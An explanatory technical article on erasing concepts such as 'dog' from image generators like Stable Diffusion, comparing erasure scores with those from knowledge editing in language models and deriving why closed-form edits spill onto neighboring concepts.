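# Specificity and Generality in Erasing Visual Concepts from Image Generators

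## What an erasure must remove and what it must leave alone

Concept erasure techniques change a text-to-image model, or the way it generates pictures, so that it stops depicting a chosen thing, person or style. Developers use them because image generators learn from pictures scraped from the web, which include the styles of living artists, the faces of real people and a lot of explicit material. An erasure should remove the chosen concept, called the target, and leave everything else the model can draw unchanged.

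The alternatives to erasure have known weaknesses. A developer can filter the training data and retrain the model, as the makers of Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in most erasure research, did for version 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours, and that version 2.0 still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts on a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. A developer can also filter the model's output, but anyone who has the code can switch that filter off.

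### From prompt to picture

Erasure methods act on particular parts of the generator. The design of Stable Diffusion comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) and has three stages.

A text encoder first splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and turns each into a text embedding, a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical space. The encoder also mixes information between words, so in "a dog on a lawn", the embedding of "lawn" contains some information about the dog. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *MACE* that this information can be enough for the model to draw the object. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

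The embeddings then enter the network that forms the image, through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers two weight matrices turn every text embedding $e$ into a key $k = W_k e$ and a value $v = W_v e$, while a third matrix turns each region of the half-formed image into a query $q$. The layer computes

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v,$$

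where $d$ is a scaling factor. Each region thus takes in a weighted mix of the values, with most weight on the words whose keys best match its query. Where the dog's body is taking shape, the word "dog" counts for most.

The image itself emerges by stepwise removal of noise. Generation starts from random noise in a compressed space, which is cheaper to work in than pixels. At each step, often one of 50, the network predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$, and the sampling procedure removes some of it. After the last step a decoder turns the compressed result into a picture. To make the picture follow the prompt closely, the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt, and the procedure exaggerates the difference:

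$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The bracket isolates what the prompt adds. This is classifier-free guidance, and the best-known erasure method consists of running it backwards.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX depart from this design by processing text and image together in transformer blocks. As *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) notes, many methods built for the older design therefore do not carry over directly. *EraseAnything++* (2026) found no separate cross-attention layers to edit in FLUX, though text embeddings and attention maps are still linearly related there. Research has been slow to move to these models. For example, in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) still ran all but a few of their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

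### Three places to intervene

The survey by Kim and Qi (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sorts erasure methods into three families. Closed-form editing computes new weights in one go, usually for the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, by solving a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{W} \left\| W c_{\text{dog}} - W_0\, c_{\text{guide}} \right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix and the guide is whatever should appear in the dog's place, so the new matrix maps the embedding of "dog" to the output $W_0$ gives for the guide. *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that such methods commonly add terms that hold the output steady for a list of other concepts.

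Fine-tuning changes the weights through many small training steps and may alter any part of the network. Intervention during generation leaves the weights unchanged and acts each time the model generates an image, for instance by pushing the prompt's embeddings away from the target or by steering each denoising step. It requires no training, but, like an output filter, it works only if users cannot access the code.

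### The basic fine-tuning recipe

Gandikota and colleagues called their method Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, and later work has used it both as a starting point and as a yardstick. It needs no pictures, only the name of the target. Training uses two copies of the model, a frozen one with weights $\theta^*$ and an edited one with weights $\theta$. At each training step the edited copy produces a partly denoised image from the prompt "dog". The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, once with "dog" as the prompt and once with none. The edited copy then learns to make this prediction when the prompt is "dog":

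$$\epsilon_{\text{edited}}(x_t, \text{dog}, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t, \text{dog}, t) - \epsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t, t)].$$

The only real difference from the guidance formula is the minus sign. Guidance pushes the image towards the prompt, whereas the edited model learns to predict what the frozen model would predict if it were steered away from the target. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the steering.

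The formula follows from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a model that makes an image $x$ less probable the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_{\theta}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c \mid x)$ as $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the logarithm and its gradient with respect to the image then gives

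$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)],$$

and since a diffusion model's noise prediction stands in for such a gradient, each term turns into one of the predictions above.

The objective has no term for hounds, wolves or cats, so the effect on them depends on which weights training changes and by how much. In their first experiments, Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by tuning only the cross-attention layers. This removed the style when the prompt named him and left other artists' styles largely intact. When they instead tuned the remaining layers, which affect the image whether or not the prompt names the concept, traces of Van Gogh also disappeared from many other artists' styles. They recommended tuning the cross-attention layers to erase styles and the remaining layers to erase nudity, which should be removed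 even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Increasing the erasure strength $\eta$ also does more damage to other concepts. With "nudity" as the target, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and reduced a classifier's accuracy at recognizing ordinary objects in the model's pictures by 7%. At $\eta = 3$, erasure rose to 88% and the loss of accuracy to 14%, and at $\eta = 10$ they reached 92% and 34%. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 therefore added nine percentage points of erasure but made the loss of accuracy almost five times as large. The paper lists this trade-off between complete erasure and interference with other concepts as a limitation of the method.

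### Efficacy, generality and specificity

Lu and colleagues set three criteria for a good erasure, using names from work on editing facts in language models. Efficacy is how fully the target disappears when the prompt uses the same wording as the edit. The picture should still look natural, so something has to replace the target; for "dog", they used the sky. Generality is how fully the target disappears when the prompt uses other wordings. Specificity is how well the model still depicts everything else.

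Their formal definitions of the last two are narrow. Generality covers synonyms, and the test words for "dog" were "canine", "pooch" and "hound". Specificity covers only prompts unrelated in meaning to the target, so it excludes related concepts such as "wolf". Later work is more demanding. According to *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), recent benchmarks emphasize side effects on neighboring concepts and the return of the target when prompts are paraphrased. For an erasure of "dog" to succeed, the edited model has to handle prompts like those below.

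| Prompt | What it tests | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a dog" | efficacy | no dog |
| "a photo of a hound" | generality: synonym | no dog |
| "man's best friend asleep on a rug" | generality: paraphrase | no dog |
| "a pet that barks and wags its tail" | generality: description | no dog |
| "a labrador on the beach" | generality: breed | no dog, if breeds belong to the target |
| "a woman in the park, leash in hand, throwing a stick" | generality: scene that implies a dog | the woman and the park, no dog |
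| "a child, a dog and a red bicycle" | generality: dog among other objects | the child and the bicycle, no dog |
| "a wolf in the snow", "a fox", "a cat" | specificity: neighbors | unchanged |
| "a castle", "an airplane" | specificity: unrelated things | unchanged |

*CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) uses "coreference" for any expression that refers to the same concept, including synonyms and identifying descriptions such as "the first mouse character by Walt Disney" for Mickey Mouse. Narrower concepts are a harder case. *CRCE* erases "puppy" and "Chihuahua" along with "dog", while Wang and colleagues count "puppy" and "labrador" among the concepts to protect.

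The woman with the leash is an example of an indirect prompt, which omits the target's name but supplies context that normally brings it into the picture. Wang and colleagues give the example "a jockey at the racetrack", which still produces a horse in some models that supposedly can no longer draw one. Leakage is when the target returns under a prompt that the erasure failed to cover. For the prompt with the bicycle, the model must drop one object and still draw the others, so a blank or garbled picture would also be a failure.

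Collateral loss is damage to any concept that the erasure should have spared. Neighbors, which are distinct concepts close to the target in meaning or appearance, are the more sensitive test of specificity, but a crude enough edit also damages unrelated concepts. Gandikota and colleagues erased "English springer", a breed of spaniel, with the version of ESD that tunes the layers outside cross-attention. A classifier's accuracy on nine other classes, including church, gas pump and golf ball, fell from 76.6% to 62.6%. Xue and colleagues therefore seem too confident when they argue that only neighbors make a worthwhile test, and that keeping an airplane while erasing "dog" is trivially easy and shows little about precision.

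### Where the demands collide

No single one of these scores is enough to judge an erasure, as two useless models show. A model that blocks only the word "dog" would have perfect efficacy. Its specificity would be close to perfect too, because it would draw wolves, foxes and cats exactly as before and fail only on unrelated prompts that contain the word, such as "hot dog". But a user who typed "hound" would still get a dog. A second model, which draws no animals at all, would not produce a dog for any synonym, breed or park scene, and it would still draw castles and airplanes. It would get full marks on a test made up of the target, its synonyms and some unrelated objects, even though it could no longer draw wolves or cats.

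Real methods come near these extremes. Wang and colleagues erased "dog" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods and classified the resulting pictures with a CLIP-based model. After ESD, 75% of the pictures from prompts that named a dog were no longer classified as dogs. The model kept 93.5% of its original accuracy on neighbors, but 17.5% of the pictures from indirect prompts still showed a dog, compared with 27% before erasure. STEREO is a fine-tuning method that trains against prompts meant to bring the target back. After STEREO, no pictures from prompts that named a dog showed one, and only 1% of those from indirect prompts did, but accuracy on neighbors fell to 1.8% of its original level.

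How bad the 1.8% is depends on what counts as a dog. The neighboring concepts in this test were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, and anyone who wanted those erased too would read 1.8% as very high generality. But STEREO also damaged concepts that no definition of "dog" would include, such as cactus and police car. It cut accuracy on these unrelated control objects to 64% of its original level, while ESD kept 96%.

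The conflict between generality and specificity could be a fault of present methods, a consequence of how models represent concepts, or a result of unclear concept boundaries. Lu and colleagues took the first view in 2024. They saw substantial room for improvement in both generality and specificity, and offered a method that, by their measurements, balanced the two better than earlier methods did. If they are right, the loss should keep shrinking as methods improve. Wang and colleagues hold that the conflict lies in the representation, because the target and its neighbors occupy overlapping regions of the model's internal activations, and an edit that moves one must disturb the other. Better methods could then reduce the loss only to a minimum that differs from one target to the next. The trouble over puppies and labradors suggests that part of the apparent conflict arises because researchers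 score an erasure before anyone has settled where the target ends. These explanations are compatible, and the practical question is how much of the loss each accounts for.

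## Scores taken over from the editing of language models

The efficacy, generality and specificity scores come from knowledge editing, which means changing one fact in a language model without retraining it. For example, a company might want its chatbot to name the new prime minister but answer every other question as before. Researchers working on image generators adopted the scores and their names because erasing a concept is a similar task. However, the scores were designed for facts, and some of what holds for facts does not hold for pictures.

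### How an edit rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the editing method ROME and the test set CounterFact, which later work on editing still uses. The paper represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the old object $o^c$ with a new one, $o^*$.

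ROME changes a single weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer of the model and treats it as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for every key $k$. The key for the Space Needle is the model's internal activation at the last piece of the name, averaged over several texts that end with it. ROME then searches for a value $v_*$ that leads the model to place the Space Needle in Paris, and rewrites the matrix so that the key returns this value:

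$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that the model computes on a large sample of Wikipedia text. Among all matrices that return $v_*$ for $k_*$, this one disturbs the rest of the memory least. The output for any other key $k$ still shifts by $\Lambda\,k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$, which tends to be large when the two keys are similar.

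Later editors that change many facts at once turn the strict requirement into a compromise. As Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, set it out, one widely used editor, MEMIT, minimizes

$$\lambda\,\|\hat{W}K_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_E - V_E\|^2 .$$

The first term penalizes changes to the outputs for the keys $K_0$ of other knowledge, and the second pulls the outputs for the edited keys $K_E$ towards their new values $V_E$. Closed-form erasure solves the same kind of least-squares problem for the cross-attention matrices, so the two fields share some mathematics as well as scores.

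### Three scores and their harmonic mean

CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements for an editor to insert. Meng and colleagues chose false ones because a model gives them a low probability at first, so it cannot pass simply by having favored the answer all along. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

| Prompt | Score | The edited model passes if |
|---|---|---|
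| "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | efficacy | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
| "Gazi University is headquartered in" | paraphrase | Glasgow is more probable than Ankara |
| "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | neighborhood | Ankara is more probable than Glasgow |

Each score is the share of prompts that pass. With $P'$ for the edited model's probabilities, and with $p$, $p_{\text{para}}$ and $p_{\text{near}}$ for the three kinds of prompt,

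$$\text{ES} = \Pr[P'(o^*|p) > P'(o^c|p)], \qquad \text{PS} = \Pr[P'(o^*|p_{\text{para}}) > P'(o^c|p_{\text{para}})],$$

$$\text{NS} = \Pr[P'(o^c|p_{\text{near}}) > P'(o^*|p_{\text{near}})], \qquad S = \frac{3}{1/\text{ES} + 1/\text{PS} + 1/\text{NS}} .$$

The overall score $S$ is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of the three is low. Meng and colleagues obtained these percentages on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters:

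| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact under almost any wording, but the model then also assigned the new place to most of the neighbors. Fine-tuning's ordinary average would be 69, but its harmonic mean is barely above the unedited model's. Limiting the weight changes protected the neighbors, but the edit then failed on half of the paraphrases. ROME did well on both, scoring only about four points below the unedited model's 83% on the neighborhood prompts. For a single edit, then, the conflict between generality and specificity came largely from the cruder methods.

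The three scores do not detect every side effect of an edit. After the limited fine-tuning had taught GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, that Liberty Island is in Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift" and note that it is easier to spot by reading than to measure.

They also tested ROME on zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, where the same three names refer to different measurements. The facts in zsRE are true, and an answer counts only if it is the model's most probable output, which is stricter than requiring it to be more probable than one alternative. Each record has one human-written paraphrase and one randomly drawn control question. For example, an edit about the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service is paired with a control question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike. Such a control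 detects very little. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered zsRE specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but it lowered the neighborhood score on CounterFact from 78.1% to 40.4%. CounterFact takes its controls from subjects that share the edited fact, such as other organizations based in Ankara, because their keys lie close to the edited one. Some erasure tests use castles and airplanes as controls, which have the same weakness as zsRE's random questions.

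Even CounterFact's neighborhood prompts may be too easy. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) puts the edited statement in front of each one, so the new fact appears just before a question whose answer should not change. A comparable test for a model with "dog" erased would ask for "a wolf beside a dog" and check that the image still shows a wolf.

### The same scores for pictures

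*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) applied ROME's approach to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to update what the generator draws, for example by making the prompt "The Prince of Wales" produce Prince William instead of Prince Charles. It edits one layer of the CLIP text encoder, about 0.24% of the model's parameters, and leaves the image-forming network unchanged.

The key again comes from the last token of the subject's name. ROME's way of finding the value worked badly here, so Arad and colleagues replaced it with a contrastive search for a value that brings the encoder's summary of "The Prince of Wales" close to that of "Prince William". The value must also keep the summary away from those of "Prince Charles" and unrelated captions such as "A cat". The closed-form update then writes the value into the layer. An edit takes up to two minutes on one graphics processor.

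For testing they assembled RoAD, the Roles and Appearances Dataset, with 100 edits. Some give a role to another person and others change how a thing looks, such as turning apples into avocados. Every edit has five positive prompts that should change ("The Prince of Wales in the park") and five negative ones that should not ("Prince Harry"). The edited model draws 25 pictures for each prompt, and a separate CLIP model judges which of two captions fits each picture better:

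$$\text{generality} = \Pr[\text{CLIP}(\text{picture}, \text{new}) > \text{CLIP}(\text{picture}, \text{old})],$$

$$\text{specificity} = \Pr[\text{CLIP}(\text{picture}, \text{old}) > \text{CLIP}(\text{picture}, \text{new})].$$

The first score is computed over the positive prompts and the second over the negative ones. For "Prince Harry", the old caption is "Prince Harry" and the new one is "Prince William". The comparison method was TIME, an earlier method for editing the cross-attention layers. TIME uses the same scores and has its own test set of edits, such as making roses blue.

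| Test set | Model | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoAD | unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |
| TIME's own | unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% |
| TIME's own | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| TIME's own | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% |

TIME scores poorly on RoAD partly because it is designed for old and new prompts that share words, and Arad and colleagues had to adapt it. The comparison is fairer on TIME's own test set, where ReFACT scores 24 points higher than TIME in generality and three points higher in specificity. Even there, ReFACT's specificity is over 16 points lower than the unedited model's. Arad and colleagues combined generality and specificity in a geometric mean, which penalizes a low score less than the harmonic mean does.

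They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the same layer. After they edited the Tower of Pisa to look like the Eiffel Tower, prompts for the Colosseum and the Statue of Liberty also produced the Eiffel Tower, and the couple was missing from the picture for "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa". They show this only in sample pictures, but fine-tuning failed the same way on CounterFact's neighbors.

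ReFACT's own failures include a visual form of essence drift. An edit that added glasses to a celebrity could change the whole face. The specificity score can miss this kind of damage because a picture for "Prince Harry" passes as long as it looks more like Harry than Prince William, even if it is a poor likeness of Harry.

### Where the parallel fails

CounterFact's paraphrases are easier than the rewordings in an erasure test. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the paraphrases always preserve "the exact subject wording". Every paraphrase of a prompt about Gazi University, for example, contains that name, and ROME stores its edit under a key computed from the name. An erasure of "dog" has to cover "hound", "canine" and "man's best friend", which don't contain the word "dog". RoAD's prompts fall between these two in difficulty. Four of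 its five positive prompts for the Prince of Wales repeat the title, and the fifth is "Heir apparent to the British throne". ReFACT's generality of 87% therefore comes from a mixture of easy and hard prompts.

The two tasks also differ in how much of the subject should change. An edit should change one thing about its subject and leave the rest, but erasure should remove the subject. In RoAD, for example, after an edit to "The President of the United States", Arad and colleagues still expect a picture of Donald Trump when the prompt names him, whereas an erasure of Trump would have to remove him under both his name and his office. They also count it as good generalization when an edit to "Apple" extends to "Granny Smith". If an erasure of "Apple" also removed Granny Smiths, that would be a success or collateral loss depending on where the tester draws the boundary of the concept.

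A more serious difference is that an edit has a right answer. The edited model must give Glasgow a higher probability than the original answer, which a ruined model would do only by chance. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied 2,000 edits in sequence to LLaMA 3 with ROME, a method designed for single edits. Accuracy on zsRE ended at 1.9% for the edited facts and 0.6% for the control questions, so the model was close to useless. On CounterFact it scored 61.5% for efficacy, 57.6% for generality and 45.4% for specificity, near the 50% that random choice between two answers would give.

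An image generator in the same state would produce no recognizable dogs. Because erasure is measured by the absence of the target concept, the generator would score 100% on both efficacy and generality, and only specificity would reveal the damage. A harmonic mean like the one Lu and colleagues use in *MACE* gives such a model zero, but it can be no more reliable than the specificity test it includes.

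One remedy is to define a correct output for erasure too. If a method replaces the dog with something definite, such as the sky, a tester can require the sky to appear, much as ReFACT's scores require Prince William. This does not work for methods like ESD, which steer away from the target without specifying a substitute. Hase and colleagues treat erasing a fact as a separate problem from replacing it, and it seems right to keep the two separate for images as well.

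A score that counts a concept's absence can also be high before any editing. Unedited GPT-J passes only 18.6% of CounterFact's paraphrases, so the edit accounts for most of ROME's 99.1%. In the dog test by Wang and colleagues, however, most pictures from indirect prompts showed no dog even before erasure, so ESD could score fairly well after removing only about a third of the dogs that such prompts produced.

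Finally, testers can get the probabilities they need directly from a language model, without sampling or a judge. Scores based on these probabilities can count an edit as successful even when the new fact is only slightly more probable than the old one, so Meng and colleagues also report the average margin. For MEND, another editing method, the paraphrase score on GPT-2 XL was 65.4%, but the average margin was only 12.2 percentage points. Erasure tests require sampled pictures and a classifier to identify what they show, and the classifier is most likely to make mistakes when the target and its neighbor look alike. If it mistakes a husky for a wolf, the tester may record a successful erasure even though the picture still shows a husky. ReFACT edits one CLIP model and uses another as the judge, so the two may also make some of the same mistakes.

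### Facts that should follow an edit and facts that should not

CounterFact does not test whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it, which researchers call its ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for these effects. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates its criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The profession of Prince's sibling should then change to that of the new person. The edit should also hold when Prince is referred to by his full name or as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". Prince's mother should stay the same.

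Cohen and colleagues found average accuracies of only 38% to 66%. Editing methods scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but much lower on logical consequences. With GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, because the model has more connected facts about them to update.

The results for aliases and descriptions are the most relevant to erasure. In *SUIT (2025)*, two newer editors, AlphaEdit and SUIT itself, scored 100% on aliases in a test of 100 single edits, but 0% when a description replaced the subject's name. If image generators behave the same way, an erasure that covers "hound" may still fail on "a pet that barks and wags its tail". The exact figures deserve little weight. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns about its own RippleEdits results that the benchmark scores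 only edits that first pass a check, so different methods are averaged over different subsets. Aliases also look harder when edits accumulate. When Huang and colleagues applied 839 edits in sequence, the existing editors scored between 53% and 69% on aliases, although at least 93% of the edits themselves succeeded.

Logical consequences carry over less well from language models to image generators. A picture of a dog has no equivalent of the profession of a sibling's sibling. The nearest case is a subtype, since erasing "dog" entails erasing "labrador". A woman with a leash makes a dog likely but does not entail one, so a test that uses such scenes measures association more than logic.

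Editing research has also shown that a successful edit can damage related facts. In *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024) added one correct answer to a list, such as a new iPhone to Apple's products. The model learned the addition, but some correct answers already on the list became less probable and some false answers became more probable. Ma and colleagues score these two kinds of damage separately, as forgetting and noise. Erasure tests could do the same, because leaving a wolf out of its picture is a different fault from replacing it with something else.

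Huang and colleagues measured both wanted and unwanted change for five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed as a result of an edit did, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same were correct before the edit and wrong after it. Damage was more common where the keys of the protected facts were closer to the edited key, but this is a correlation, as no one varied the distance experimentally. More wanted change did not always come with more damage. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, produced the most wanted change (68.2%) and the least damage (54.5%), while AlphaEdit produced nearly as much wanted change (66.8%) with far more damage (71.2%).

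Huang and colleagues' method determines the new values for a whole neighborhood of facts together and skips edits that look unlikely to work. On GPT-J, it raised the alias score from the previous best of 68.4% to 76.5%, and the score for preserving the subject's other facts from 56.2% to 65.6%. About 3% fewer edits succeeded. Better methods can evidently improve both scores at once, although about a third of those other facts still failed the test.

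Such gains may stop below some threshold. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the constraints that protect other knowledge let through only a fraction $\beta$ of a planned change. For the edit to work, the part that gets through must have at least size $m$, and the blocked part must not exceed $\tau$. When $\beta < m/(m+\tau)$, no size of planned change meets both conditions. The result is about editing, and the model is considerably simplified, but it shows how a conflict can be unavoidable for some targets and absent for others.

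The closest relative of erasure in language models is unlearning, which removes knowledge without putting anything in its place. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested eight unlearning methods that remove knowledge useful for biological weapons from Llama 3. They wrote some 353,000 multiple-choice questions on topics at graded distances from the removed ones and plotted the loss against distance:

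$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c') = x}\,[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,].$$

Here $c$ is the removed topic, $c'$ a topic at distance $x$ from it, and $U$ the accuracy of the original model $\theta$ or the changed model $\theta'$. With all eight methods, the loss of accuracy was greatest near the target, and with nearly all of them it shrank with distance. Earlier evaluations of the same methods on a general knowledge test had found almost no harm. Generality was also poor, because accuracy dropped much less on new questions about the removed topics than on the original test questions. Since low accuracy on the removed topics counts as success, a broken model can score well in unlearning, as it can in erasure, and testing on more distant questions is the safeguard against this.

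A curve of this kind would suit image generators better than two lists of concepts to remove and to keep, but the distance measure would have to be chosen more carefully. Rinberg and colleagues measure distance between the texts of Wikipedia articles, and the articles nearest to the one on Agent Orange, the herbicide, include those on a music album and on blood oranges. A measure based on words would also miss the similarity between concepts that only look alike.

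The shape of the curve differed between methods but was nearly identical across four families of language models, so Rinberg and colleagues infer that the damage is a property of the method. This supports the view that better methods will reduce it. Yet all eight methods damaged the topics closest to the target, which fits the claim in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) that ripple effects arise mainly from correlations in a model's internal representations. The damage seems to start in topics whose representations are correlated with the target's and then spread to a distance that depends on the method.

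## Why one edit reaches synonyms and neighbors alike

The cause of ripple effects is easier to see in image generators than in language models, because the simplest way to edit a generator has an exact solution. That method is TIME, which ReFACT outscored in both generality and specificity. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) introduced it in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to change the defaults a generator uses when a prompt leaves a detail open, such as red for roses. TIME changes attributes rather than erasing concepts, but closed-form erasure uses the same calculation with a different goal.

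### The loss and its solution

TIME takes a source prompt, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, such as "a pack of blue roses". The text encoder turns both into embeddings, and TIME pairs the embeddings that come from the same word. "Blue" has no partner in the source prompt, so TIME drops its embedding, but the encoder has already mixed some of the meaning of "blue" into the embedding of "roses". The edit changes the cross-attention matrices so that "roses" alone produces roughly the same key and value that "roses" in "blue roses" produced before the edit.

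Take the key matrix, with $W$ for the original and $W'$ for the edited version. Let $c_i$ be the source embeddings, $c_i^*$ their partners, and $k_i^* = Wc_i^*$ the keys that the edit aims for. TIME minimizes

$$\sum_i \|W'c_i - k_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W' - W\|^2 .$$

The first term pulls the source embeddings towards their new keys. The second penalizes every change to the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives

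$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i k_i^* c_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists whenever $\lambda$ is positive, so the solution is unique. The same formula, with values in place of keys, gives the new value matrix. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. TIME edits all of these matrices in about 0.4 seconds.

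### One edited embedding

Suppose the edit concerns a single embedding $c$ with the new key $k^*$, and write $\Delta = W' - W$ for the change to the matrix. The condition that the derivative is zero becomes

$$\Delta\,(\lambda I + cc^{\top}) = (k^* - Wc)\,c^{\top}.$$

Because $(\lambda I + cc^{\top})c = (\lambda + |c|^2)\,c$, multiplying by the inverse only divides the right-hand side by $\lambda + |c|^2$. The key for any other embedding $c'$ therefore shifts by

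$$\Delta c' = (k^* - Wc)\,\frac{c \cdot c'}{\lambda + |c|^2}.$$

The first factor is the change planned for the edited word, which is the same for every $c'$. The fraction determines how much of that change applies to $c'$, and it depends on $c'$ only through the dot product $c \cdot c'$, which measures how similar the two embeddings are. An edit to "dog" therefore carries over to "hound", as it should, if their embeddings are similar. It also carries over to "cat" to the same extent if the embedding of "cat" is just as similar to that of "dog".

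Changing $\lambda$ cannot separate synonyms from neighbors. The edited word's embedding $c$ shifts by the fraction $|c|^2/(\lambda + |c|^2)$ of the planned change. The shift of another embedding $c'$ relative to that of $c$ is $c \cdot c'/|c|^2$, because $\lambda$ cancels. A larger $\lambda$ therefore weakens the edit for the target, its synonyms and its neighbors in the same proportion. When several embeddings are edited, $\lambda$ no longer cancels exactly, because it weakens some parts of the edit more than others.

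ROME's update has the same structure. ROME corrects the similarity for directions common among the model's keys, while TIME uses the plain dot product.

### "Cat" moves more than "guide dog"

Xue and colleagues argue for choosing the concepts to erase and keep by meaning instead of distance. To support this, they measured how far other expressions lie from "dog" in CLIP's embedding space. "Cat" (0.419) and "pig" (0.466) were closer to "dog" than "service dog" (0.533) and "guide dog" (0.539) were, even though erasing "dog" should spare cats and pigs.

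These distances can be put into the formula once it is clear how long the vectors are. For vectors of length one, distance and dot product are related by

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\,c \cdot c', \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \cdot c' = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 .$$

Xue and colleagues list both the distance and the cosine similarity for 30 expressions, and all 30 pairs fit this relation to within rounding. The vectors are therefore normalized, and the dot product equals the cosine similarity. For "cat" it is $1 - 0.419^2/2 = 0.912$, and for "guide dog" it is $1 - 0.539^2/2 = 0.855$. With $|c| = 1$, each expression receives the fraction $(c \cdot c')/(\lambda + 1)$ of the change planned for "dog":

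| Expression | Should it change when "dog" does? | Similarity to "dog" | Share of the change, λ = 0.1 | Share of the change, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | 1.000 | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| pooch | yes | 0.917 | 83.3% | 45.8% |
| cat | no | 0.912 | 82.9% | 45.6% |
| pig | no | 0.891 | 81.0% | 44.6% |
| wolf | no | 0.873 | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| service dog | yes | 0.858 | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| guide dog | yes | 0.855 | 77.7% | 42.7% |
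| hound | yes | 0.838 | 76.2% | 41.9% |
| hyena | no | 0.720 | 65.5% | 36.0% |

The edit moves "cat" more than "guide dog" at both settings, and would at any other. Of the 15 expressions for dogs on the list, 11 are less similar to "dog" than "cat" is. The expressions for dogs are still more similar to "dog" on average, at 0.886 compared with 0.816 for the 15 concepts to keep, but the two groups overlap heavily.

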